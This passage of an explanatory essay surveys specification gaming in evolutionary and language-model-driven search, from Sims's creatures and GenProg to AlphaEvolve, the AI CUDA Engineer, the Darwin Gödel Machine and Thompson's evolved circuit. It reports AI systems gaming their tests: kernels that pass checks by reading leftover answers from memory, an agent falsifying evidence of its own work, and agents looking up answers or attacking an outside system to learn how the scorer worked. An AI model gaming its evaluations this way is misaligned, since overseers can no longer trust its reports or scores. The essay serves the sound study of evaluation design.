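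Selection can also steer a search away from an exploit. The walker with two-metre legs beats every upright walker with the same reach and pace, but one with 34 cm legs topples and covers only 41 cm. If mutations change leg length by a centimetre or two, selection will eliminate the longer-legged mutants long before their descendants' legs could reach two metres. But a search that includes very long legs in its first generation may find the exploit immediately.

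### Gaps in the score

Most of the best-known cases come from Lehman and colleagues, who asked researchers for first-hand accounts of surprising results.

Sims first scored walking creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over, and some turned somersaults to travel farther. He therefore let each creature collapse into a heap before its trial.

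When Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jump, he first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes it produced a tall tower that stood still. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started out lowest. Some scores rose almost tenfold. When he watched these creatures, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked its foot, the block that had started lowest, off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. A score based on whichever block is lowest at each moment would have closed this loophole, because some part of a toppling pole is always near the ground.

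Some of the clearest cases involve software. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs, and its fitness function counts how many tests a repaired program passes. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no items out of order.

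*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk by one of GenProg's creators, describes a similar result with a small web server. The function that receives data from users had a security flaw, and GenProg removed the whole function, which none of the five tests used. When the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair. More tests also led to a better repair of the sorting program.

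A score can also omit requirements that experts consider too obvious to mention. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that scored twice as well as two types of design that earlier work had identified as probably the best. It met all the formal specifications, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer used a standard geological criterion to search for rock layouts that would explain the echoes from underground explosions. The search found layouts with very high scores, but an expert dismissed them as chaotic piles of rock that nobody with any experience would accept.

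### Errors in the simulator

Sims's first swimming creatures gained energy from the arithmetic of his simulator. It used the Euler method, which calculates a body's next position and speed as if nothing changes during each short time step. For a part that swings back and forth as if on a spring, each step multiplies its energy by

1 + (2πfh)²

where f is the number of swings per second and h is the length of the step in seconds. The energy of a real part would not grow at all. With steps of a millisecond, a part that swings once a second gains about 4% in a second, which may be too little for anyone to notice. One that swings ten times a second ends up with about 51 times its original energy.

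Sims's creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. He corrected the problem, and his published simulator uses a more accurate method that shortens its time steps when the estimated error is large. His jumping creatures exploited a bug in the collision code that threw a creature into the air if two of its body parts touched at the corners in a certain way.

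Nick Cheney and colleagues saw something similar when they evolved soft robots to move along the ground. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed those cells out with a strong upward force, and the robots vibrated quickly across the floor.

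The length of the time step matters because a cell falling at one metre per second sinks one millimetre into the ground in a millisecond and one centimetre in ten milliseconds. If the simulated ground pushes back like a spring, sinking ten times as deep gives the cell 100 times as much energy. The researchers raised the minimum robot size, added damping where robots touched the ground, and changed how the simulator set its time steps.

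In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The score favoured low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. He expected a difficult search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The evolved software applied a force so large that the number exceeded what the simulator could store and rolled over to zero, just as a counter that can hold numbers up to 65,535 returns to zero at 65,536. The simulator therefore recorded no force on the pilot.

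When a researcher fixes one loophole in a fitness function, the search may then find another, as Lehman's paper on AI safety describes. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own well-tested energy model as the score. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

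Whether something counts as an exploit depends on what people wanted. Researchers at the University of Freiburg used evolution strategies to train a player for the Atari game Q\*bert. It found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without starting the second, after which the platforms blinked and the player kept gaining points. This raised the record for a computer player from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. Even developers of the original game had not known about the bug. The result is a success if the goal is the highest possible score, but it is weak evidence of how well the program plays Q\*bert.

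### Conditions of the test

Some exploits depend on how or where researchers run the test. Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. An organism can copy itself faster if it performs certain calculations on numbers the system supplies. Ofria wanted to prevent this kind of improvement so that he could study how organisms withstand harmful mutations. After each mutation, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

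Copying speeds stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same numbers. Organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers, so the test did not measure how fast they could copy.

Ofria then supplied random numbers, as in the normal environment. This helped, but organisms evolved that performed the useful calculations only some of the time. One that performs a calculation half the time has a 50% chance of passing the test. Suppose it then leaves 20% more copies per round than its rivals. After four rounds, its descendants have made up for the risk of deletion, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.1, and they continue to pull ahead. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each family line in the normal environment and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. Discover (2005)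 described the basic experiment 13 years before Lehman and colleagues published their collection.

Mutants that happened to copy themselves slowly in the test survived, and those that copied themselves quickly did not. This could happen without any organism representing the test or having any aim, including deceiving Ofria.

The tic-tac-toe case comes from a graduate class that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. Students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose outputs could specify squares extremely far away. Networks that opened with such a move won many games because opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed. A program that stored the board as a rectangle would need a trillion squares to reach a move a million rows and a million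 columns away. Lehman and colleagues don't report a fix, but a rule against very distant moves would have prevented the crashes.

GenProg had similar problems. In one experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with a file that contained the right answers. One program deleted the file, and with it missing, the test gave perfect scores to every program in the population. In another case, GenProg's software and the test software interpreted an error code differently, so a program that always crashed passed the test. Weimer suggests checking, before using a test, whether it passes an empty program, one that never finishes or one that always crashes. A roboticist could similarly test a fitness function on a robot that stands still or falls over.

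Evolved designs can also exploit a pattern in the test. Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues wanted to evolve neural networks that learned which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored nearly all their sensor input, which made the researchers suspicious. The experiment had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of what it had done last time. The researchers fixed this by presenting the objects in random order.

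### Programs that survive mutation

Whether a design persists depends on its offspring surviving mutation as well as on its own score. In early experiments, evolved programs grew so long that testing them became very slow. The researchers could delete much of the code without changing what the programs did.

Suppose a program needs ten instructions and each of its offspring receives one random change. If the program contains only those ten, the change always hits one of them. If it also contains 90 instructions that do nothing, the change hits a necessary one only 10% of the time. The longer program scores the same as the shorter one but leaves more working offspring.

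When researchers let the mutation rate itself evolve, it fell to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so turning them off helps in the short run, but a population without mutations can't improve.

### Surprises worth keeping

Searches also find unexpected solutions that people welcome. Cully and colleagues, for example, trained a six-legged robot to recover from damage. One cell in its map was for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground, and the team assumed it would stay empty. The search filled it with a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

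The score for each cell was walking speed, and the elbow gait satisfied every condition. In one sense the gait used a loophole, because the map recorded contact only by the feet. This didn't need fixing, because the researchers wanted many different ways to walk in case the robot was damaged.

Researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, then searched for ways to move a small box around a table. They expected the arm to push the box clumsily. Instead, the search found movements that struck the box in just the right way to force the gripper open around it. This undermined the purpose of the experiment, but the same behaviour might be useful if a gripper jammed.

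Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for real two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. They wondered whether evolution would find Braitenberg's standard hand-made solution, which steers directly towards the light with small corrections. Many of their robots instead spun towards it in loops. The spinning robots still worked at high speed, when the standard solution could not correct its course quickly enough, and they were less likely to get stuck in corners, although spinning looks inefficient. Watson and Ficici found that a very large share of possible genotypes produce spinning, while the standard solution needs a delicate balance. A search is more likely to find a common solution than a rare one, whether or not people expect it.

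The same selection process produces both exploits and useful inventions, including electronic circuits that rely on unintended physical effects. A person has to distinguish between them because their scores don't show the difference.

### Can exploits help to test a simulator?

Some researchers see exploits as a useful by-product, because they can expose software errors that would otherwise remain hidden. Lehman and colleagues call this "unintended debugging". *2019 Evolutionary Algorithms Review* lists simulator testing among the uses of evolutionary algorithms, because they explore a simulator differently from an engineer. An aircraft experiment led Feldt to propose using evolution to find software bugs, and his work contributed to the field of search-based software engineering.

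This is a reasonable defence if someone examines the winning designs and can correct the simulator before anything depends on it. Even then, the method finds only errors that raise scores. If an error makes good designs fail in the simulator, the search discards them and nobody has a reason to investigate.

Exploits may exist even if a search finds none. If 100,000 random designs contain no exploits, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than three in 100,000 designs overall are exploits. At a rate just below that limit, a search of a million designs would still find about 30.

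### How common are exploits?

The cases above show that exploits occur in many kinds of search, but not how often they occur. Lehman and colleagues received 90 submissions and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection. The researchers involved were co-authors, which makes the accounts more reliable than stories passed on at conferences, though some describe events from more than 20 years earlier. Nobody counted the searches that went as planned, so the 90 submissions could have come from 900 projects, a rate of 10%, or from 90,000, a rate of 0.1%.

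The collection is biased in both directions. The organisers asked for surprising results and chose the most striking ones. But researchers usually leave such problems out of their papers and report only the final version of an experiment, and the collection can't include exploits that nobody noticed. Feldt became suspicious because his results were almost perfect, but if an error had improved them by 5%, he might have published them.

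Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their cases that surprises are common. In his paper on AI safety, Lehman says that nearly all practitioners have seen a sensible fitness function produce undesirable behaviour. These judgements are based on experience and may well be right, but they are not measurements. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers on how often they are surprised. That would help, but the survey would need separate questions about exploits, because some surprises, such as elbow-walking, are not faults.

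*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) makes a much stronger claim, arguing that genetic algorithms can fail in every category of its classification, "suggesting a path towards unbounded risk". Its evidence includes the tic-tac-toe player, Sims's falling creatures and the robot arm with the disabled gripper. Finding an example in every category shows that the failures are varied, but not how often they happen or how much harm they do. Most of the cases in the collection only wasted researchers' time and embarrassed them. A few affected systems outside the experiment. Weimer reports that GenProg created programs that emailed developers so often that Amazon's cloud service warned the team about spam.

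#### A count from program repair

The best systematic count in this literature concerns software. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the published repairs from GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE. They checked whether the repaired programs gave the right outputs in the original tests, then whether the repairs were correct.

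| System | Defects attempted | Defects reported as repaired | Gave right outputs in the original tests | Correctly repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Many of the reported repairs gave wrong outputs but passed because the tests were weak. Some tests checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not whether its output was right. Of the 110 GenProg patches that did give the right outputs in the original tests, 104 were equivalent to deleting part of the program. Some introduced new security flaws.

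So GenProg correctly repaired only 2 of the 18 defects for which it passed properly run tests. This case also weakens the claim that people find exploits quickly, because several papers had analysed GenProg's repairs, but Qi and colleagues could find none that had systematically checked whether they were correct.

They then reran the searches that had produced incorrect patches, using stronger tests, and GenProg found no patches at all. One likely reason it found no correct patches is that the changes available to it could rarely produce one. Another is that most of the faulty programs already passed every test but one, so a partial repair could get closer to correct without improving its score.

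Evolution was not the main cause of the bad repairs. RSRepair searches at random, and most of its repairs were wrong too. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, which can only remove functions from a program. It found correct repairs for three defects and passed the tests for 27, at least as many as any of the other three systems. Even a very simple search will find a way to pass the tests when deleting code is enough.

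Qi and colleagues were promoting an alternative, but they published their patches and new test cases so that others could check the results. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, GenProg's creators, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), consider many of the original system's design choices less important than its role in showing that a computer could generate useful repairs at all.

These rates don't carry over directly to robots, because a program can often pass a test by losing a function that the test doesn't use, whereas a walking robot that loses a leg will usually score worse. However, Smith, Barr and colleagues, who studied GenProg and another repair tool on 998 bugs, point out that researchers who use the same tests to produce and judge a repair can't distinguish a correct repair from one that merely fits those tests. Researchers face the same problem when they evolve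 and evaluate a robot in one simulator.

Nobody appears to have made a similar count for evolved robots. To do so, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as an exploit and keep the winner of every search, including abandoned searches. They would then have to test each winner in a different simulator or build it.

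## Do searches that use language models exploit loopholes too?

GenProg changed programs at random and kept the changes that passed its tests. Newer systems use a language model to write the changes, and their developers have found that these systems exploit loopholes too. The language model affects which candidates are generated, but the system still selects among them by score.

As in the robot searches described earlier, the language model receives some earlier candidates and their scores before it writes the next program, reward function or robot design. Given the first table of imaginary walkers, for example, it could propose shorter legs because walker D fell with long legs and a quick step. It can also change several related parts of a program in one edit, which random mutation rarely does without breaking the program.

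### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is a system from Google DeepMind that evolves computer programs. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain, the user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that gives each new version one or more scores. The system then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
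2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores, and any equations or papers the user has added.
3. Ask a language model for an edit, which consists of a passage from the parent's code and the text that should replace it.
4. Apply the edit to create a child program.
5. Run the child and score it, starting with small, easy tests so that faulty programs drop out early.
6. Add promising children to the database with their scores.

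The database uses ideas from MAP-Elites to keep a variety of programs available as parents. Two language models write the programs, a fast one that produces many ideas and a slower, more capable one that produces occasional better ones. When Novikov and colleagues removed the evolutionary part and gave the models the same initial program every time, the results were clearly worse on both problems they tested.

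One of AlphaEvolve's programs helps to assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the available machines:

priority = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. If a job would use half of both on one machine, the priority is −3. If it would use half the free processor capacity but only an eighth of the free memory on another, the priority is about −4.9. The scheduler chooses the first machine, where the job would leave equal shares of the free processor capacity and memory. Measurements after Google introduced the formula showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

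AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel (a small program that runs on a specialised chip) used to train Google's Gemini models. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than it did with the rules experts had written, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The work took days instead of several months of engineering.

Both tasks left little room for exploits. The scheduling formula only ranks machines that can already run the job. In the kernel, AlphaEvolve could change how a matrix multiplication was divided into blocks, but not the multiplication itself. The researchers also kept half of the input sizes for a separate test. When AlphaEvolve edited another kernel's code more freely, human experts checked that the final version would be correct for every input.

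#### Loopholes in mathematical checks

Loopholes are a concern even in mathematics, which seems well suited to this kind of search because a computer can check the answers. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which describes AlphaEvolve's use on many mathematical problems, warns of loopholes in the verifiers, the programs that do the checking.

A verifier may, for instance, test a condition at only some points when it has to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10πx) is zero at all of these points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes. Checking at random points would reveal the negative values, and requiring a proof for the whole interval would rule out such cases.

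Novikov and colleagues faced a similar risk when they searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, because a method that was only approximately correct might be accepted. Their evaluation function therefore rounded the numbers in each method to the nearest whole or half number before checking that the method was exact. One method they found multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method of this kind.

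Users write their own evaluation functions, so the quality of these checks will vary as such systems spread. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* now documents the system for customers. Open-source alternatives include *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

### The AI CUDA Engineer and its missing speed

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models and evolution to write faster kernels for Nvidia's graphics processors. The system compared each kernel with the same operation in PyTorch, a standard software library, and scored its relative running time if the outputs matched. Sakana AI claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times.

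According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that they avoided the correctness check by exploiting how the evaluation code used memory. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reports that outside testers could not confirm the speed-ups and that the company then acknowledged the flaw.

A kernel can pass such a check without doing any work if the test reads its output from memory that still contains the right answer from an earlier calculation. The kernel then appears both correct and extremely fast. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark that Sakana AI used, lists this among the common exploits.

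Sakana AI's researchers later revised the system and examined the benchmark. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report an average speed-up of 3.13 times over PyTorch on 200 tasks. When they excluded the tasks they considered flawed, the average fell to 1.49 times, eliminating more than three quarters of the apparent gain.

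Some of the lost gain came from correct and useful code, including two of the researchers' examples of "cheating". In one task, the kernel had to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which contains only zeros off its diagonal. The PyTorch version multiplied all the zeros too. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, that takes a billion multiplications instead of a million. The evolved kernel skipped the zeros and ran 51 times as fast. A customer might welcome this kernel, although it mainly shows that the PyTorch version was badly written.

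The other task put data through a long calculation, reduced the result to one number at each position, and then applied softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The share of a single number is always 1, so the long calculation could not affect the answer. The evolved kernel skipped it and used 1.0, which was correct, with a comment in the code giving the reason. It ran about 124 times as fast as PyTorch.

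The researchers excluded almost 90 of the 200 tasks, most of them because a language model judged the PyTorch version inefficient. The 1.49 figure is therefore a more cautious estimate of the system's skill, but the difference between the two averages doesn't measure how often the system cheated.

#### Stronger tests and their limits

Lange and colleagues built a benchmark that tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting values and measures its speed in more than one way. The best kernels for the forward calculations of neural networks ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. Some of the simpler ones lost their advantage on input sizes that the search had not used, just as a walking robot evolved on one floor may fail on another.

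They also added three language-model reviewers, which check each kernel for compilation, memory and numerical errors before it goes to the graphics processor. With these reviewers, the share of valid kernels rose from 55–70% to 80–85% in the forward calculations. Each reviewer classified about 73–82% of kernels correctly on a set that was half correct and half faulty, where guessing would give 50%.

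This accuracy saves computing time but is too low to keep out every exploit. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of exploits and a search produces ten different ones. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one exploit gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. That exploit may outscore every legitimate kernel.

Developers of later kernel systems have added other safeguards. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with Sakana AI's public collection on 59 problems. The researchers started with Sakana AI's fastest correct kernel for each problem. If a review found that it gamed the test or just called PyTorch, they rejected it and tried the next fastest.

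*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes a system whose agents can edit the kernel but not the tests, the data or the reference program. Its developers argue that this ensures that all measured gains come from better kernels, but a kernel that does nothing could pass the unaltered tests by relying on an answer left in memory.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the evolutionary loop to the software that writes the edits. Their system evolves coding agents, each made up of a language model and the program that gives it tools and instructions. An agent can rewrite that program, but its language model stays the same.

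In each round, the system picks a parent and is more likely to choose agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads records of its test results, suggests an improvement and adds it to its code, which creates a new agent. The system tests this agent on programming tasks and keeps it if it can still edit code, even if its score is low. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of faults from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

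Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher score is also better at improving itself. Exploits undermine this assumption because they let an agent inflate its score, which improves its odds of becoming a parent. In one case, an agent raised its score by falsifying evidence of its own work.

The researchers ran the agents in isolated environments under human oversight and kept their changes traceable. The agents also couldn't edit the rules for choosing parents. Some other systems remove part of this restriction. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This gives them more ways to improve, but also more ways to raise their score without doing better work.

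*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole family line is. This could filter out an agent that did well by luck, but it would not remove an exploit that descendants inherit, because they would score well too.

### Rewards written for robots

Eureka and similar systems use a language model to write the reward that trains a robot's controller. Such a reward can have the same loopholes as one written by a person. Suppose a model writes a reward that gives a walking robot 5 points per time step for staying upright, plus 1 point for each metre per second of speed. A robot that stands still scores 5 points per step. One that walks at 0.6 metres per second scores 5.6 while it stays upright, but if it has a 30% chance of falling halfway through the trial and scoring nothing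 afterwards, its average is 4.76, so training would favour standing still.

In LACE-CRAFT, Wen and colleagues limit this problem by separating the reward from the score that decides which robots survive. The language model writes the reward, but it can't change the score, which adds up the robot's distance from its starting point over the trial. A robot that learns to stand still scores almost nothing and loses to one that walks.

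This score also has gaps, because it doesn't measure how the robot moves. A robot that slides along on its back can score as well as one that walks. One of LACE-CRAFT's language-model agents receives images of the robot's movement and suggests corrections, so it might detect the problem, but its assessment doesn't affect which robot wins the round.

A system that remembers earlier searches could also pass exploits on. Auto-Robotist, the robot-design agent by Wang and colleagues, chooses which design skills to reuse according to this formula:

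usefulness = (1 + total gain) / (2 + number of tests)

Each test adds between 0 and 1 to the total gain, depending on how far the new robot outscored its parent. An untested skill has a usefulness of 0.5, and one with the maximum gain in each of four tests has about 0.83. A gain from a simulator error counts the same as any other, so a skill based on an exploit could spread from one search to the next. Since Auto-Robotist writes its skills in plain language, someone reading the library might spot the exploit sooner than they would in a list of voxels.

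The comparisons of these robot systems rank them by performance, which can't reveal how often a language model's reward led to behaviour nobody wanted.

### Does understanding the goal prevent exploits?

A language model can use knowledge that an ordinary fitness function leaves out. It may have learned, for example, that a lens 20 metres thick is useless, even if the specifications don't mention thickness. So we might expect it to propose fewer exploits than random mutation does.

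AlphaEvolve's users can describe their goal in plain language. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with the system, reports that they still spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before the system reliably moved towards valid solutions. Part of the difficulty was that the experts discovered some requirements only after seeing results, so they couldn't have included them in their initial description.

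Models also take shortcuts when the request is clear. The Scaling Intelligence Lab found that some models asked to write a CUDA kernel called existing library functions instead, and others wrote a kernel but never used it. In the matrix multiplication work, Novikov and colleagues asked the model for numbers close to integers or half-integers, but also enforced exactness in the evaluation function.

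A model whose proposals usually serve the goal may still produce an exploit in a long search. If a better understanding of the goal reduced exploits from one in 100 proposals to one in 1,000, a search of 5,000 proposals would still almost certainly contain at least one. If that exploit had the highest score, the search would keep it and show it to the model as an example of a good solution.

A language model's understanding would help more if it also influenced selection. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to express as a formula, such as simplicity, and discard programs that fail this grading. But the grade becomes another score, and the search can find programs that the grader rates too highly.

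Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performed better when its prompt included extra information about the problem. They measured scores, not exploits, so the result doesn't show whether the information made the programs more faithful to the goal. Researchers could test this by running the same search with and without a description of the goal, then having people inspect the winning programs without knowing which search produced them. Current evidence shows that describing the goal doesn't reliably prevent exploits, but not whether it makes them rarer.

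### Are the exploits harder to notice?

Alternatively, a more capable model might find exploits that random mutation would miss. For example, small mutations can't easily produce the imaginary walker with two-metre legs. A language model that reads the formula could calculate that very long legs would raise the score and lengthen them in one edit. It could also reject the design because a walking robot should stay upright.

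The softmax kernel is an example of the first possibility. A comment in its code gives a valid mathematical reason for the shortcut, so the model didn't depend on making a lucky change that then scored well. An unused kernel can also mislead someone reading the code, because the code still contains what the user asked for.

There is some evidence that more capable models exploit tests more often. NIST, the US standards agency, examined how AI agents performed on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string of text. Some agents searched the internet for published solutions. NIST found only two models succeeding this way, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Both were newer and more capable than the others, and GPT-5 did it more often than o3. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents in an evaluation had attacked an outside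 system, apparently to learn how the scorer worked, though this was not evolutionary search.

These examples don't show that language models' exploits are subtler overall. Looking up an answer is not subtle, and outsiders investigated Sakana AI's speed-ups because they were suspiciously large. Blind evolution has also produced hard-to-detect exploits, such as those of Ofria's digital organisms.

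## Can people understand how an evolved machine works?

An engineer can usually explain a machine part by part, because somebody chose each part for a purpose. Nobody does this for an evolved design, so people have to work out afterwards how it functions. The most famous attempt concerns an electronic circuit evolved at the University of Sussex. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how Thompson evolved it by testing every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulator.

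### Thompson's circuit

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of logic cells. A computer can change what each cell does, and which neighbours it connects to, by writing to the chip's memory. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of a 64 × 64 grid, and each genotype was a string of 1,800 bits that configured those 100 cells.

The circuit received a tone of either 1 kHz or 10 kHz and had to output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock or an external timing component for this, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell responds within about five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible.

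Fitness was essentially the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones. Each of the 50 circuits in a generation took about five seconds to test, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation produced 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. The output looked right by generation 3,500, and the last stray pulses disappeared around generation 4,100.

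To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held the output of a randomly chosen cell constant and tested the circuit again. If it still worked, he left that cell constant and tried another. The circuit needed only 32 cells. But holding some cells constant made the circuit worse even though no path of wires led from them to the output. One of them badly damaged performance when held constant, although its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

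The circuit worked perfectly across the 10 °C range in which it evolved. It began to make errors at 43 °C, when Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb, and at 23.5 °C, when he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and the population needed another 100 generations to recover. It also performed worse on a different chip of the same model.

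### What the later analysis explained

In 1999, Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published an analysis that explained most of how the tone circuit works. People still often repeat the earlier claim that Thompson did not know how it worked. Davidson had reported this about one of Thompson's evolved circuits in a 1997 magazine article, *Creatures from primordial silicone*.

Redrawing the circuit as if its cells were ordinary logic gates gave three connected parts, A, B and C. Whenever the input is high, A and B settle into fixed states within 20 nanoseconds and stay there. C contains a loop that holds the output steady. The output changes only after the input drops, so the circuit must be responding to how long the input was high, which is 0.5 milliseconds for the slow tone and 0.05 milliseconds for the fast one. The output settles within 200 nanoseconds of the drop.

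The circuit's ability to keep time was puzzling, because nothing in it seemed active while the input was high. Thompson and Layzell measured its power consumption, monitored its internal signals and built a detector for very short pulses, but found no activity that could explain the timing. A simulation of the circuit did not work, and neither did a copy made from separate chips.

They then went back through the evolutionary run to the first ancestor that distinguished the two tones at all. Its output oscillated at one frequency after a long pulse and at another after a short pulse. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency, although the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutation between them had therefore changed something that a logic diagram doesn't show.

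Part A of the final circuit oscillates in a similar way. The length of the pulse affects how the oscillation starts, and parts B and C turn the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation into a steady output. This depends on precise delays in the wires between the parts. The unconnected cells are next to those wires or on their route, and changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as disturbing the cells.

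Thompson and Layzell explained how the circuit uses the stored length of the pulse, but they could not identify the property of the silicon that stores it. They guessed that a tiny unintended capacitance slowly charges or discharges, but they had not confirmed this.

### Circuits that use their surroundings

Some evolved circuits depend on objects outside the circuit. In 2002 Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described an attempt to evolve an oscillator from ten transistors, which a computer could connect in different ways through a board of switches. The target frequency was 25 kHz. For any output above 60 Hz, the fitness function was

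fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, and k a constant. The first term rewarded any strong output, even noise. Layzell had included it because random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so the search needed something else to select at the start.

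Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and those signals stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond test. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to ground. Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the output frequency by as much as 30%.

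More recent hardware has the same problem. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on a modern FPGA and copied it to three other chips of the same model. It produced no output on two of them and a completely different frequency on the third. A simple oscillator they designed by hand ran on all four chips they tried, at frequencies within about 6% of each other. The evolved circuit had the harder task of matching a set frequency, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evolution.

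### Why evolved designs are hard to read

As the first section explained, people find machines easiest to understand when the parts form nearly separate modules. If a machine has 20 parts and any of them can affect any other, an analyst must consider 190 pairs. Grouping the parts into four modules of five reduces this to 40 pairs of parts within the modules and six pairs of modules.

A fitness function normally doesn't reward a design for being easy to understand. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1996), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, point out that evolution does without many of the simplifications that make hardware design manageable for people, though this has drawbacks. A mutation that connects two distant parts or exploits some physical effect survives if it raises the score, even if it makes the design much harder to follow.

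Designs evolved in simulation are easier to study in one respect, because the simulator contains only the effects programmed into it, and a researcher can record all of them. A simulated robot can't depend on a soldering iron unless someone has modelled it, but its parts can still interact in ways that are hard to separate.

### Selecting for simpler wiring

Researchers can change what selection favours. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved neural networks of up to 23 nodes to examine an eight-pixel image. Each network had to report whether the left and right halves each contained an object. A network can solve this task by processing the halves separately, but it can also solve it with connections running throughout the network.

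One version of the experiment rewarded only correct answers, while the other also penalized connections by the sum of their squared lengths. Because performance mattered more, the algorithm applied this penalty in only a quarter of its comparisons. Each version had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

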